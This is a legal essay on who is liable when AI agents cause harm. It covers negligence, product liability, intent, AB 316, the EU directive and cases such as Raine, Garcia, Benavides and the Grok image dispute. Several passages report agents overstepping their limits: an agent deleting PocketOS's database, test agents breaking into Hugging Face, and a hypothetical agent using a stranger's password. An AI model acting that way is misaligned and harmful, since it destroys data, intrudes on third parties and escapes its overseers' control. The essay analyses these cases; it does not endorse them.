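The court would then draw a causal graph, a map of how people, companies and AI systems influenced one another, and use it to divide blame among developers, the firms that adapt models, deployers and users. The main example resembles Case B. A user asks an agent for a report on market trends, and the agent starts several other agents, which copy protected material on a huge scale. The user can say that the request was innocent. The graph is meant to show which human choices made the copying possible.

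Such a graph would be useful for the PocketOS deletion. It would have lines from the company that stored the key, the company that designed the guardrails, the company that trained the model and the company that carried out the deletion without delay. A judge could cover each line in turn and ask whether the database would have survived without that company's action.

The framework's stand-in for intent is harder to accept. The agents that attacked Hugging Face pursued their goal for days and wrote down the risks, so they would rank high on both intent and foresight. But a hacking case depends on what a person at OpenAI intended, and an agent's persistence is weak evidence of that. It might show that OpenAI trained the agent to be persistent, which is a fact about design. The framework is therefore more useful for a negligence claim, where design and foresight matter directly, than for a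 charge that requires intent.

Gervais and Nay go further, arguing, in the law firm Jones Walker's summary, that the puzzle of autonomy disappears "once legal intent is understood functionally rather than metaphysically." Courts cannot see into a defendant's mind, so they infer intent from conduct, and they also attribute intent to companies, which have no minds. Gervais and Nay call an AI system that initiates actions and pursues goals a "phantom agent", and think courts can reason about its intent in a similar way.

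They are right that courts infer intent from what people do. If the agent searched for a password, tried it on the library's site and downloaded the pictures, a court could reasonably describe its conduct as purposeful. The comparison with companies is less helpful, because a court that decides a company intended something usually starts with an employee who did and attributes that employee's state of mind to the company. In Case C, the court would have to attribute a machine's purpose to a person who did not share it. Someone who wants that result needs a separate reason for choosing that person, such as control or profit.

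Under Roman law, a slave had no legal personality but could trade with a fund that the master had set aside. *Operational Agency* explains that the master owed the full debt if the slave had acted on the master's orders, but only up to the value of the fund if the deal was part of managing it. A modern version could make the shop owner liable in full for what she ordered and up to a fixed sum for anything else the agent did. But the Roman rule applied to people who had chosen to do business with the slave. The picture library never agreed to deal with the agent, so it would have little reason to accept a limit.

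| Approach | Who answers in Case C | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Agent as employee | Whoever counts as the employer | Which of the three that is, and whether an agent can commit a wrong |
| Innocent agent | Nobody, unless someone wanted the intrusion | What to do when nobody did |
| Objective standards | Anyone who designed, hosted or used the agent unreasonably | Whether a careful user still pays, and how to divide the loss |
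| *Operational Agency* | Those whose choices made the intrusion possible | How to turn causes into shares, and how to prove a person's intent |
| Phantom agent | Nobody until a court adds a rule for choosing a person | What that rule should be |

Of the five, only the innocent-agent rule is already settled law for something that cannot be guilty, but nobody is responsible under it in Case C. Objective standards are the best choice for compensating the library, since they do not require a court to treat a program as if it had a mind or were an employee. For crimes, a legislature should define a new offense, such as recklessly running a dangerous agent, rather than leave courts to stretch a statute that requires intent to cover carelessness.

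### The excuse that California removed

After the attack on Hugging Face, Rutherford (2026) warned in *OpenAI Breach Puts Every AI Agent Deployer on Notice* that any organization whose agents can reach other people's systems may have a legal problem it does not know about. California's AB 316 makes that problem harder to dismiss because it bars the defense that an AI system acted autonomously, but it does not make every such organization liable.

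Suppose the library sues the shop owner, the software company and the developer for negligence in California. Under AB 316, none of them can use the defense that the agent did it by itself. But the library must still prove carelessness, so the software company may win if it can show that it tested the agent thoroughly and blocked it from using login details that nobody had given it.

The law does even less for a claim that requires intent, because the plaintiff must prove intent before any excuse matters. A developer that says "none of us intended this" is pointing out that the library has not proved part of its case, which is different from blaming the machine. California also cannot remove an intent requirement from a federal statute.

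AB 316 also doesn't determine which defendant is liable. If the rental businesses sued over the deleted database, the law would bar PocketOS, Cursor and Anthropic from arguing that the agent caused the harm autonomously. It wouldn't affect Railway's defense, because Railway neither supplied nor ran the agent. The companies could still argue over which of them had been careless.

The federal government is also relying on liability. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best way to guarantee safety is to make sure "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", as Stanciuc reports. He and David Sacks, the White House's former chief AI adviser, think existing liability law works better than new rules. In October, after Anthropic disclosed the false police tip, the White House's Super Intelligence Force told AI companies to report incidents and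 repair any harm.

Bessent's statement describes a policy more than the current law. A negligence claim against a developer may well succeed, but a claim under the hacking statute probably would not. An instruction from the White House does not give the picture library a right to sue. Some members of Congress have responded with bills that would make developers liable in more cases. For PocketOS, it is also unclear who the "creators" are, since Anthropic trained the model and Cursor built the product that gave it access to PocketOS's files.

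## How do negligence and product liability divide the blame?

A developer can be liable for negligence or for a defective product even if nobody else has done anything wrong. The injured person does not have to prove that the developer encouraged a user or shared a user's purpose. A negligence claim is about the developer's own care, and a product liability claim is about the design, manufacture or warnings of the product it sold.

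A product's lawful uses also carry less weight in negligence than in contributory infringement, where they can defeat a claim. In negligence, they are only one reason to think a risk was worth taking. A court could accept that an agent does a great deal of good and still hold its developer liable for leaving out a cheap safeguard.

Negligence and product liability claims mainly help people who have suffered physical injury or property damage. The photographer cannot avoid *Cox* by suing the developer for negligence, because federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that merely restate an infringement claim.

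### Who owes a duty of care

Someone whose activity creates a foreseeable risk of physical harm normally owes a duty of care to the people at risk. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan considers ordinary negligence the only form of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today.

Judges limit the duty when the harm comes through another person's misconduct. A car dealer need not check that a customer has a driver's license, even though some unlicensed customers will cause accidents. Ramakrishnan thinks AI developers need similar protection in some cases. In one example, a model teaches a beginner to program so well that the student learns to break into a cryptocurrency wallet. In another, a university carelessly adapts a developer's model to diagnose rare diseases, and a patient is misdiagnosed. Making developers liable in such cases merely for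 supplying the model would give them a strong reason to withhold useful abilities.

Some people in the AI industry go further and argue that the developer of a general-purpose model should never be liable for misuse. Ramakrishnan rightly rejects this too. A dealer who hands the keys to a visibly drunk customer cannot rely on the rule about licenses, and a developer that keeps helping a user whose messages describe a planned attack is in a similar position.

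A wider gap in the law concerns people who lose only money. In a 1931 New York case, accountants who had carelessly audited a company owed nothing to a lender who relied on their report, because they had no special relationship with the lender. Ramakrishnan imagines an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer failed to test it properly. Under the traditional rule, the developer would owe the customer nothing.

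The picture library in Case C has the same problem if the agent copied its pictures but damaged nothing. Ramakrishnan proposes a new duty for developers to take care not to release agents that do things that would be intentional wrongs or crimes if a person did them. Entering a closed library with a stranger's password fits that description. The duty would be the developer's own, so it would not matter that an AI agent has no legal duties to break. Until courts accept the proposal, the library has a weaker negligence claim than someone whose house burns down because of an agent's mistake.

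### What counts as careless

A developer breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable developer would. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) divides the developer's task into making the agent reliable and telling people how to use it reliably.

No single score measures reliability. A program that examines medical scans can miss a tumor or report one that isn't there. Missing a tumor is usually worse, so a careful developer will accept some false alarms, but too many make the program useless. Testing also has to stop once further rounds would cost more than they are worth. Herbosch adds that a developer whose program has outperformed human experts should still make any improvements it reasonably can.

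Herbosch counts anyone who puts an agent to work as a "deployer", which would include the shop owner. She must choose an agent that suits the job and supervise it as far as is practical. If she cannot follow what it is doing, a court would ask whether she should have relied on it at all, and whether she should have kept relying on it after seeing its results. The more she knows about the agent's limits, the more Herbosch would expect of her, which also gives developers a reason to explain those limits.

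The usual objection to negligence is that nobody can guard against conduct that nobody can predict. Herbosch replies that a defendant need only foresee the general kind of harm. But this reply depends on AI systems being limited to specific tasks and failing in familiar ways, such as a wrong diagnosis or a collision. Herbosch concedes that with more general systems, even the kind of harm might be unforeseeable. Agents that browse, write code and spend money are already far more general than a diagnostic program, and Ramakrishnan thinks the possible misuses of a general model are much harder to foresee than those of a narrow one.

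Developers, like users, can foresee a risk more easily once it has caused harm. After an agent deleted PocketOS's database and other agents broke into Hugging Face, developers cannot plausibly claim that they could not foresee an agent using login details nobody had given it.

Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises a different doubt about whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Negligence law has never required people to eliminate risk, so a careful driver who injures a pedestrian may owe nothing. Hawthorne's doubt is therefore best understood as an argument for strict liability, and its strength depends on how much harm remains after everyone has taken care.

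Victims also have to prove carelessness. Ramakrishnan suggests they could do so even though nobody fully understands how a model works, because courts already judge carmakers by their policies, release decisions and accident rates, and could judge AI developers the same way. He would also let a jury infer carelessness from an obvious malfunction alone, such as a chatbot endorsing a user's psychotic delusions.

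Causation is a harder problem. If a developer skipped a safety test, the victim must show that the test would have prevented the injury, perhaps by leading the developer to find and fix the fault. Weil, the law professor who warned that nobody may be liable for some agents' acts, sees this difficulty as a reason for strict liability. Ramakrishnan answers that courts often relax the requirement when it would defeat a whole class of deserving claims. For instance, if a company failed to give a warning, some courts presume that the victim would have heeded it.

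### A worked example

An invented example shows how autonomy can change who should take precautions. Suppose the shop owner's agent writes assembly instructions for her lamps. Without precautions, there is a 2% chance each year that a wiring mistake starts a fire that does $100,000 of damage to a customer's house. The expected loss, meaning the average over many such shops, is 2% of $100,000, or $2,000 a year.

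The owner can check the instructions, which takes $300 worth of her time. The developer can spend $500 on a safeguard that compares the instructions with the manufacturer's wiring diagram.

At low autonomy, the owner supplies the diagrams and reads every draft. Her check cuts the risk to 0.5%. The safeguard cuts it only to 1.2%, since it cannot detect whether she supplied the wrong diagram. At high autonomy, the agent finds the diagrams itself and rewrites hundreds of pages whenever a supplier changes a part. The owner can only skim the pages, so her check cuts the risk less, to 1.8%. The safeguard now also covers the agent's choice of diagram and cuts the risk to 0.5%.

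If both of them act, the reductions multiply. At low autonomy, the check leaves 25% of the original risk and the safeguard leaves 60%, so together they leave 15% of it, or a 0.3% chance of a fire. At high autonomy, they leave 90% and 25%, which makes 22.5% of the original risk, or a 0.45% chance. Adding the cost of the precautions to the expected loss gives these totals:

| Precautions | Total cost at low autonomy | Total cost at high autonomy |
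|---|---|---|
| None | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| User's check | $800 | $2,100 |
| Developer's safeguard | $1,700 | $1,000 |
| Both | $1,100 | $1,250 |

The cheapest arrangement is for only the owner to act when autonomy is low and only the developer to act when it is high.

A well-known test of negligence, which Judge Learned Hand set out in a 1947 case about a barge that had broken loose, works in much the same way. Under this test, a person is negligent if they skip a precaution that costs less than the expected loss it would prevent. At low autonomy, the owner's $300 check prevents $1,500 of expected loss, so she is negligent if she skips it. At high autonomy, the check prevents only $200, so she may skip it, but the developer is negligent if it omits a $500 safeguard that would prevent $1,500 of expected loss.

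At low autonomy, the developer's duty depends on what users do. The safeguard prevents $800 of expected loss if the owner doesn't check the instructions, which is more than the safeguard costs, but only another $200 if she does, which is less. A developer with many such customers should therefore add the safeguard if it expects fewer than half of them to check. It cannot assume that most will check, because people readily approve what agents propose.

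The example assumes that autonomy makes the user's check less effective and the developer's safeguard more effective, but an agent that explained its work clearly might make checking easier. The example also assumes that both parties know the risks, that each precaution removes the same share of the risk whether or not the other is in place, that money fully measures the harm, and that the safeguard does not block useful work. Juries rarely have such exact figures. The software company that built the agent on the developer's model could also take precautions.

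Some fires happen even under the best arrangement. At high autonomy, an expected loss of $500 remains after the developer adds the safeguard. Customers bear that loss under negligence law because nobody was careless, but the developer would bear it under strict liability.

Ramakrishnan opposes strict liability as a general rule, mainly because developers would pay for all the harm while receiving only part of the benefit. A developer that had to pay whenever someone misused information about medicines might make its model refuse to discuss safe doses.

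He also argues that negligence law can discourage some disasters better than strict liability. A company worth less than a trillion dollars might have to choose between a release with a 1% risk of causing a trillion dollars of damage and a more profitable one with a 1% risk of causing five trillion. Under strict liability, either disaster would bankrupt the company, so it would have no reason to choose the safer release. Negligence law gives it a reason, because a company that has taken care may owe nothing.

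These are good arguments against strict liability for every misuse and for catastrophes. They are weaker in the case of the lamp fires, because a developer can insure against a few burned houses and include the premiums in its prices.

### Misuse, superseding causes and shares of blame

A careless developer may still escape liability if there was a superseding cause, a later event so unusual, or so clearly another person's doing, that the law no longer holds the developer responsible. Foreseeable misuse rarely qualifies. A contractor that leaves explosives in an unlocked shed near a school cannot avoid liability just by blaming the teenager who takes them, because the risk of theft was the reason to lock the shed.

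This defense is most likely to succeed in Case A, where a user deliberately orders the harmful act. It may still fail if many users had given similar orders and a simple filter would have blocked them. In Case B, the user sets a lawful goal and the agent picks a harmful way to reach it, so no deliberate wrongdoer comes between the developer's carelessness and the injury. Greater autonomy weakens the defense because fewer independent human choices separate the design from the harm.

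A user might instead argue that the agent's surprising act was the superseding cause of the harm. California's AB 316 doesn't allow the AI's autonomy alone as a defense, but a defendant may still try to show that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

When a jury divides the blame under comparative fault, it can also assign a share to the victim. If the lamp customer had ignored a burning smell and the jury put 10% of the blame on him, he could recover $90,000 of his $100,000 loss. The percentages depend on the jury's view of each party's conduct, so they don't have to match the costs in the example. A party that took reasonable care should have no share.

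### When is an AI system a product?

Someone who sues under product liability must first show that there was a product. Lawyers have traditionally thought of products as physical things, and a developer that runs a model on its own computers looks more like a seller of services. Herbosch nevertheless expects American courts to treat AI agents as products. Ramakrishnan reports that the law is unsettled. In 2025, a Missouri appeals court held that the Lyft ride-hailing app was a product. In 2023, a California trial court had held that social media platforms were not products, but it let negligence claims against them continue.

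The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida made the first major ruling on a chatbot in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Character.AI is an app where people talk with chatbots that play fictional characters, celebrities and others. According to the complaint, 14-year-old Sewell Setzer III became addicted to it within a couple of months of downloading it in April 2023. He died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google, which had supplied the company with cloud services and later licensed its model. The defendants argued mainly that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output and that the app was not a product.

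On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed, including wrongful death, but dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress, according to Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025). She reasoned that the app was a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app," as quoted in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

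That line is hard to draw for a chatbot, because what it writes depends on how the company designed it, but it is easier to draw for an agent. A missing approval step, or access to passwords the job does not require, is part of the design, and entering someone's account is not an idea or expression. Conway's reasoning may therefore suit claims about agents' actions better than claims about chatbots' words.

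The ruling was preliminary and came from a single trial judge. Ramakrishnan notes that Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle the case along with four related ones, so no appeals court will review the ruling. Goldman warns in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that early victories like this one may give plaintiffs false hope.

A plaintiff must also prove a defect, and an error alone is not enough, since every AI system makes errors. Courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. This is hard to apply to a technology that people know is imperfect. Under the other test, a design is defective if the maker could have reduced foreseeable risks by adopting a reasonable alternative design, and the product was not reasonably safe without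 it. This test is close to negligence and to Hand's comparison of costs. In Case C, the picture library could propose, as the alternative design, an agent that uses only the login details its user has given it.

Inadequate warnings can also make a product defective. Warnings help users who can act on them, but a warning to the shop owner does not protect the picture library. Manufacturing defects bring the strictest liability, because the maker is liable even if it took all possible care. Herbosch suggests that courts could treat bad training data as a manufacturing defect, like a flawed component. No established line of cases supports this, and it would give plaintiffs an incentive to blame every error on the data.

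Unlike negligence law, product liability is mostly limited to products that a business sells or distributes commercially. Ramakrishnan points out that it would miss many harms from models that a company uses only internally, gives away or fails to protect from theft. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during OpenAI's tests, so even a court that regarded the models as products might find that OpenAI had not sold them.

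### The misuse defense in Raine

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025, after months of conversations about suicide with ChatGPT. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in San Francisco that August, his parents allege a defective design and a failure to warn. They plead each allegation under both strict product liability and negligence, so they would still have the negligence claims if the court ruled that ChatGPT is not a product.

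The complaint alleges that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 of Adam's mentions of suicide, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*. The complaint calls his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices." Ramakrishnan adds that the Raines accuse OpenAI of squeezing months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI responds that it tested the model thoroughly and built in guardrails.

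OpenAI also blames Adam's use of ChatGPT, claiming that the harm resulted from his "misuse, unauthorised use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of the product (IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine*). The company relies on its usage policies, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm (PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide*). The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was faulting Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine's ChatGPT Rule Violations as Potential Cause*).

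The policies are weak evidence that the use was unforeseeable, because a company that bans a use has evidently thought of it. Under California's standard jury instructions, misuse defeats a product claim only if it was the sole cause of the harm and was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. If more than 200 messages were flagged, as alleged, OpenAI would find it very hard to show that the use was unforeseeable. OpenAI may do better by disputing causation. It has pointed to Adam's existing mental illness, and courts have often treated suicide as a superseding cause, though with exceptions. It could also ask the jury to assign part of the blame to Adam, but the law generally expects less care from a minor than from an adult.

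Courts have not settled whether OpenAI is liable for such deaths, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes families in a San Francisco courtroom who are still waiting to find out. Tech Justice Law (2026) announced three new negligence suits on October 16, and The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) counted 33 coordinated cases against OpenAI by December 1.

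### Cars that share the driving

Courts and legislatures have more experience with automated driving, where they have had to divide responsibility between a person and a machine. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S through Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot system on. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran through a T-junction and hit a parked SUV, killing 22-year-old Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside it, and seriously injuring her companion, Dillon Angulo.

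In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for and had encouraged them to trust it too much. Tesla blamed the driver, McGee, whose foot on the accelerator had overridden the car's automatic speed control. On August 1, 2025, a federal jury in Miami found the car's design defective and its warnings inadequate. It put 67% of the blame on McGee and 33% on Tesla.

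The jury set compensation at about $129 million. Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, because Florida generally makes each defendant pay only for its own percentage of the fault. The jury also ordered Tesla alone to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which brought its total to about $243 million. McGee had settled separately with the plaintiffs. Tesla said after the verdict that it would appeal. In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

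Autopilot required the driver to watch the road, so the car was not driving itself. The case is more like one in which a user is supposed to approve each step an AI agent takes but stops paying attention. The jury gave the driver most of the blame, but it did not accept that his carelessness excused a design that made such carelessness more dangerous.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the government authorize a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The safety standard must be at least that of careful and competent human drivers. While the system is driving, the person in the driving seat (the "user-in-charge") generally commits no offense if the car speeds or drives dangerously. A company called the authorized self-driving entity, often the manufacturer, answers to regulators for how the car drives. The government has aimed to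 bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

This transfers some responsibility away from the user, but not all of it. The user-in-charge is immune from criminal liability for the driving, but must stay fit to drive and take over when the car gives proper notice. The immunity ends if the notice period runs out without a response. The user also remains responsible for matters such as insurance. An older statute, from 2018, covers compensation. Under it, the insurer normally pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

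A similar immunity would be much harder to design for users of general-purpose agents. Driving is one activity with detailed rules, and regulators can compare a car's accident rate with that of human drivers. No comparable standard exists for an agent that may book a flight and then rewrite a database. A passenger also has little influence over the car beyond choosing a destination, whereas an agent's user can give it an unlawful goal, hand it passwords or remove its safeguards. Courts can usually identify when an authorized car's system took over, but a user and an agent may share decisions throughout a job. Compulsory motor insurance also provides money for an injured pedestrian, while someone harmed by an agent has no such assurance.

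The comparison works better for narrow agents. A legislature could set a standard for an agent that only pays invoices, require its developer to carry insurance, and protect users who leave its safeguards on.

### Europe's rule on continuing control

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive settles the dispute about whether software is a product by expressly including software and AI systems, however the customer receives them. It applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, but excludes free and open-source software that is not supplied commercially. An injured person must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it does not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider the product's reasonably foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning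 after release.

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. It loses this defense if the product is still under its control and the defect comes from software, an update, a connected service or the lack of an update needed for safety. A developer that hosts an agent and changes its model every few months therefore cannot rely on the agent having been safe at launch. If people download the model and run it themselves, the developer may keep the defense, unless it continues to supply updates.

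Under the directive, a manufacturer that keeps control of its product is responsible for the product's safety for longer. Control matters much less in American law on contributory infringement, as *Cox* showed.

The directive also makes some defects easier to prove. A court can order the developer to disclose relevant evidence and must presume a defect if the developer fails to do so. It must also presume a defect if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during reasonably foreseeable use, a rule that resembles Ramakrishnan's proposal for American negligence law. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

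Only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data. They cannot claim for property used exclusively for professional purposes, or for data used even partly for those purposes. A family like the Raines could therefore bring a claim in Europe. The photographer could not use the directive to recover a lost license fee, and a company that owned the picture library could not use it at all.

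The directive also treats a user's carelessness differently than Florida law does. A manufacturer's liability to the victim is not reduced when a third party helped cause the damage, though it can be reduced when the victim was at fault. If a defective car and an inattentive driver together injured a pedestrian, the manufacturer would owe the pedestrian full compensation and have to recover the driver's share itself.

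## Must developers restrict what their models can do?

American law rarely requires a developer to build a particular restriction into its model. More often, it makes the developer pay damages after someone gets hurt, if a careful company would have included the restriction. Several bills in Congress would go further.

### Five kinds of restriction

A developer can leave a capability out of the model, for example by removing material about breaking into computers from the training data. It can train the model to refuse some requests, or run separate filters on requests and outputs. It can limit which sites, files, passwords and payment accounts an agent may use. It can check who its users are and close the accounts of those who break the rules. It can also monitor the system while it works and keep the power to stop it.

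Most of these restrictions work only if the developer runs the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), anyone with suitable computers can run and change it.

| Restriction | Could it prevent Case A, where the user orders the copying? | Case B, where the agent picks protected pictures? | Case C, where the agent uses a stranger's password? | What happens once the weights are public? |
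|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving a capability out | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | It lasts until someone trains the capability back in |
| Refusals and filters | Yes | Yes, by checking outputs | Sometimes | Users can drop the filters and train the refusals away |
| Limited permissions | Sometimes | Yes, by allowing only licensed sources | Yes | Whoever runs the agent sets them |
| Vetting users | Yes, if the user has a record of infringement | No | No | The developer can no longer do it |
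| Monitoring and stopping | Sometimes | Sometimes | Yes, if it is fast enough | The developer can no longer do it |

Leaving out a capability is the most lasting restriction but also the least selective. An agent that could not save pictures from the web would not infringe in Case A or Case B, but it would be of little use to a shop. Removing knowledge of hacking would do little in Case C, where the agent only entered login details it had found. It would do more to prevent intrusions like the one at Hugging Face, where the models exploited security flaws.

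A filter that checks only the request can stop Case A but not Case B, where the shop owner's request for free pictures was unobjectionable. To prevent Case B, the developer would have to check the pictures, perhaps for watermarks, before the agent published them. In Case C, the most direct remedy is to limit the agent's permissions, because an agent that can use only the login details its user has given it cannot enter the library with someone else's. The software company that built the agent may be better placed than the developer to set that limit.

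Vetting works only against people who intend to do wrong or have done it before. Anderson points out that a service people can use without registering, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, cannot identify repeat infringers. Monitoring helps only if someone acts on it in time. PocketOS lost its database in nine seconds, and the OpenAI staff who traced an alert to the agents let the test continue.

### An omission or a design choice?

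Secondary liability gives developers almost no duty to adopt any of these restrictions. Under *Grokster*'s footnote 12, *Cox* and *Hikma*, merely failing to prevent wrongdoing does not make a supplier liable. A developer that could block requests for a named photographer's pictures with a day's work, but chooses not to, is therefore not a contributory infringer. Vicarious liability is the main exception, because a company that profits directly from infringement must use its power to supervise.

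Negligence and product liability law treat the same missing filter as part of a design someone chose. A carmaker that leaves out the brakes cannot defend itself by saying it merely failed to act. But even here, the developer need not adopt one particular restriction. It could guard against Case C by limiting permissions or stopping suspicious logins, and a court would weigh the burden of either against the harm it would prevent. Requiring a developer to remove a useful capability would seldom be reasonable when a less burdensome restriction would be enough.

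Regulators can impose duties before anyone gets hurt. The European Union has begun enforcing its AI Act, under which regulators can fine companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions or label AI-generated content, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026). The act also requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks. This requirement is closer to a duty to restrict what models can do, although it leaves developers considerable choice about how to comply.

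### The cost of keeping control

A developer that publishes its model's weights gives up most of the five kinds of restriction it could use if it hosted the model. Oddly, copyright law has tended to favor developers that publish. Anderson warns that the rules may "reward a lack of oversight, and disincentivize responsible AI governance."

*Cox* removed much of this penalty for control. Knowledge alone no longer supports a contributory claim, so a developer can study how customers misuse its model as long as it does not encourage them. Control still exposes the developer to vicarious claims, but one that hosts its model, charges a flat fee and blocks the infringement it finds probably faces little risk from them.

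However, *Cox* also reduced the pressure on developers to act. A developer that finds widespread infringement and ignores it is now as safe from a contributory claim as one that stops it. The old rule discouraged some companies from looking for infringement, but it also put those that found it and did nothing at risk of liability. In copyright, the ruling therefore made it safer for developers to keep control but didn't give them much reason to use it.

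Negligence law handles the problem better, at least in principle, because it lets courts also judge the developer's decision to give up control. Suppose a developer publishes a model with strong hacking skills whose only safeguard is a filter that anyone can delete. If a careful developer would have foreseen the deletion and kept the model on its own computers, the developer cannot excuse itself by saying that it had no power over later users.

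A court would also have to consider the benefits of publication. Anderson mentions that outsiders can check published models, find bias in the training data and build competing products. He also notes that some academics oppose publishing language models that people are likely to use for substantial infringement. The balance may differ between models, because one that sometimes copies song lyrics does less damage when misused than one that can break into hospital computer systems.

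### Anderson's replacement for the staple-article rule

Anderson would replace the staple-article rule with a test borrowed from product liability. He builds on work by the law professors Peter Menell and David Nimmer, who argue that copyright liability has its roots in tort law. They also argue that Congress chose not to change the judge-made rules on secondary liability when it rewrote the Copyright Act in 1976. In their view, the U.S. Supreme Court should have applied a tort test in *Sony* instead of borrowing a patent rule. The Court would then have asked whether a safer recorder was feasible when Sony made the Betamax, and whether the reduction in harm would have outweighed the loss of usefulness. They think Sony would still have won, because the feasible alternatives would have hindered lawful recording and done little for copyright owners.

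Anderson's version, "RAD-plus", adds a company's policies and processes to reasonable alternative design (RAD), because these matter more for a hosted service than for a recorder. A court could consider whether the developer had attacked its own model to find weaknesses (red-teaming), filtered requests and outputs, cut off repeat infringers and let outside researchers examine the model. The developer would be liable if a reasonable design, policy or process could have reduced the foreseeable infringement and, without it, the product was "prone to facilitating direct copyright infringement".

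Under this test, the photographer in Case B could argue that the agent should have searched only for pictures licensed for commercial use. If that limit cost little and left the agent nearly as useful, the developer could be liable even if it had never encouraged copying. The developer would not be liable if the picture carried no name or watermark and no available filter could have identified it. The photographer would still have to show that the shop owner or someone else had infringed. Anderson also suggests a stronger version, with penalties for poor safeguards even when nobody has alleged an infringement.

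Anderson would pair the stricter test with protection from vicarious liability, which Congress could grant to developers that take reasonable precautions. Staying in touch with users would then no longer count against them. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (2025) describes a similar exchange for AI agents, in which companies would get immunity in return for measures such as outside audits.

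The Digital Millennium Copyright Act already protects internet services from liability through an exchange of this kind, but Anderson explains why it suits AI badly. The Act relies on copyright owners to find infringing copies online and ask the host to remove them. An AI output is usually visible only to the user who requested it, so the owner has no web address to report. By the time the picture appears on the lamp shop's site, the developer no longer controls the copy.

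*Cox* prevents lower courts from adding a test of reasonable design, so Congress would have to add one. Anderson, writing before the ruling, thought judges were more likely than Congress to abandon the staple-article rule.

Another objection is that the test requires evidence that is hard to get. A photographer who must show that a better filter was available needs to know what filters the developer had and what its tests found, but developers keep much of this secret. Anderson partly answers this by counting a refusal to let outsiders study the model as an unreasonable process. That gives developers a reason to allow such study, but it may also force them to reveal weaknesses that attackers could use.

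The standard would also change over time. A filter that nobody could build in January may be common by December, and a jury might hear the case three years later. Anderson considers this an advantage because fixed rules from 1998 have aged poorly. But he warns that developers may avoid inventing safeguards for fear of having to adopt them. He considers this risk greater in copyright than in ordinary product safety, because buyers want a car that does not injure them, while some customers may prefer an image generator that copies.

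Restrictions could also block lawful uses. The test accounts for lost usefulness, but a developer owes damages only for the infringement it misses, not for the parody or licensed copy it blocks, so a cautious company would block too much. This could be particularly hard on a photographer who wants an agent to edit her own published work, because the filter may recognize the picture without identifying her as the photographer.

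Anderson and his critics could both claim to defend small companies. He thinks the present rule favors developers with a lot of capital and that the leading ones can afford more exposure to liability. But a large developer can also afford red teams, databases of protected works and years of litigation, while a university that publishes a model may have none of these. A court could expect less of a small developer, though that would leave the photographer with less protection against it. On the whole, the proposal fits Case B better than the staple-article rule does, because it depends on who could have prevented an unwanted copy. It would work best if Congress also specified a few precautions that are enough for small developers.

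### The dispute over Grok's images

A dispute about sexualized images brought much closer scrutiny to developers' safeguards. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, a chatbot made by X's owner, xAI, to edit photographs of real women to show them in bikinis or less. Grok often complied and posted the results publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including roughly 23,000 that appeared to show children.

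This was close to a pure Case A. The users chose the person, the photograph and the change, leaving only the details to Grok. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, considered users responsible and warned that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as for uploading it.

Regulators pursued the companies anyway. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened an investigation of X on January 12, 2026. California's attorney general began investigating xAI two days later and soon ordered it to stop producing and distributing such images. On January 26, the European Commission opened proceedings over whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks before adding Grok's features to its service. Ashley St. Clair, a writer whose pictures users had altered, sued xAI in New York, alleging among other things that Grok was unreasonably dangerous as designed. xAI sued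 her in Texas, where its terms of service require users to bring their claims. None of these steps established that xAI was liable.

The reaction suggests that a system's capabilities and safeguards matter even when its autonomy is low. Critics complained that xAI had offered a tool that could do this to anyone's photograph and had not prevented it. That complaint did not depend on Grok having chosen the victims. In August 2025, xAI had also introduced a "spicy" setting for its image and video generator, which a plaintiff could cite as evidence of what the company wanted users to make.

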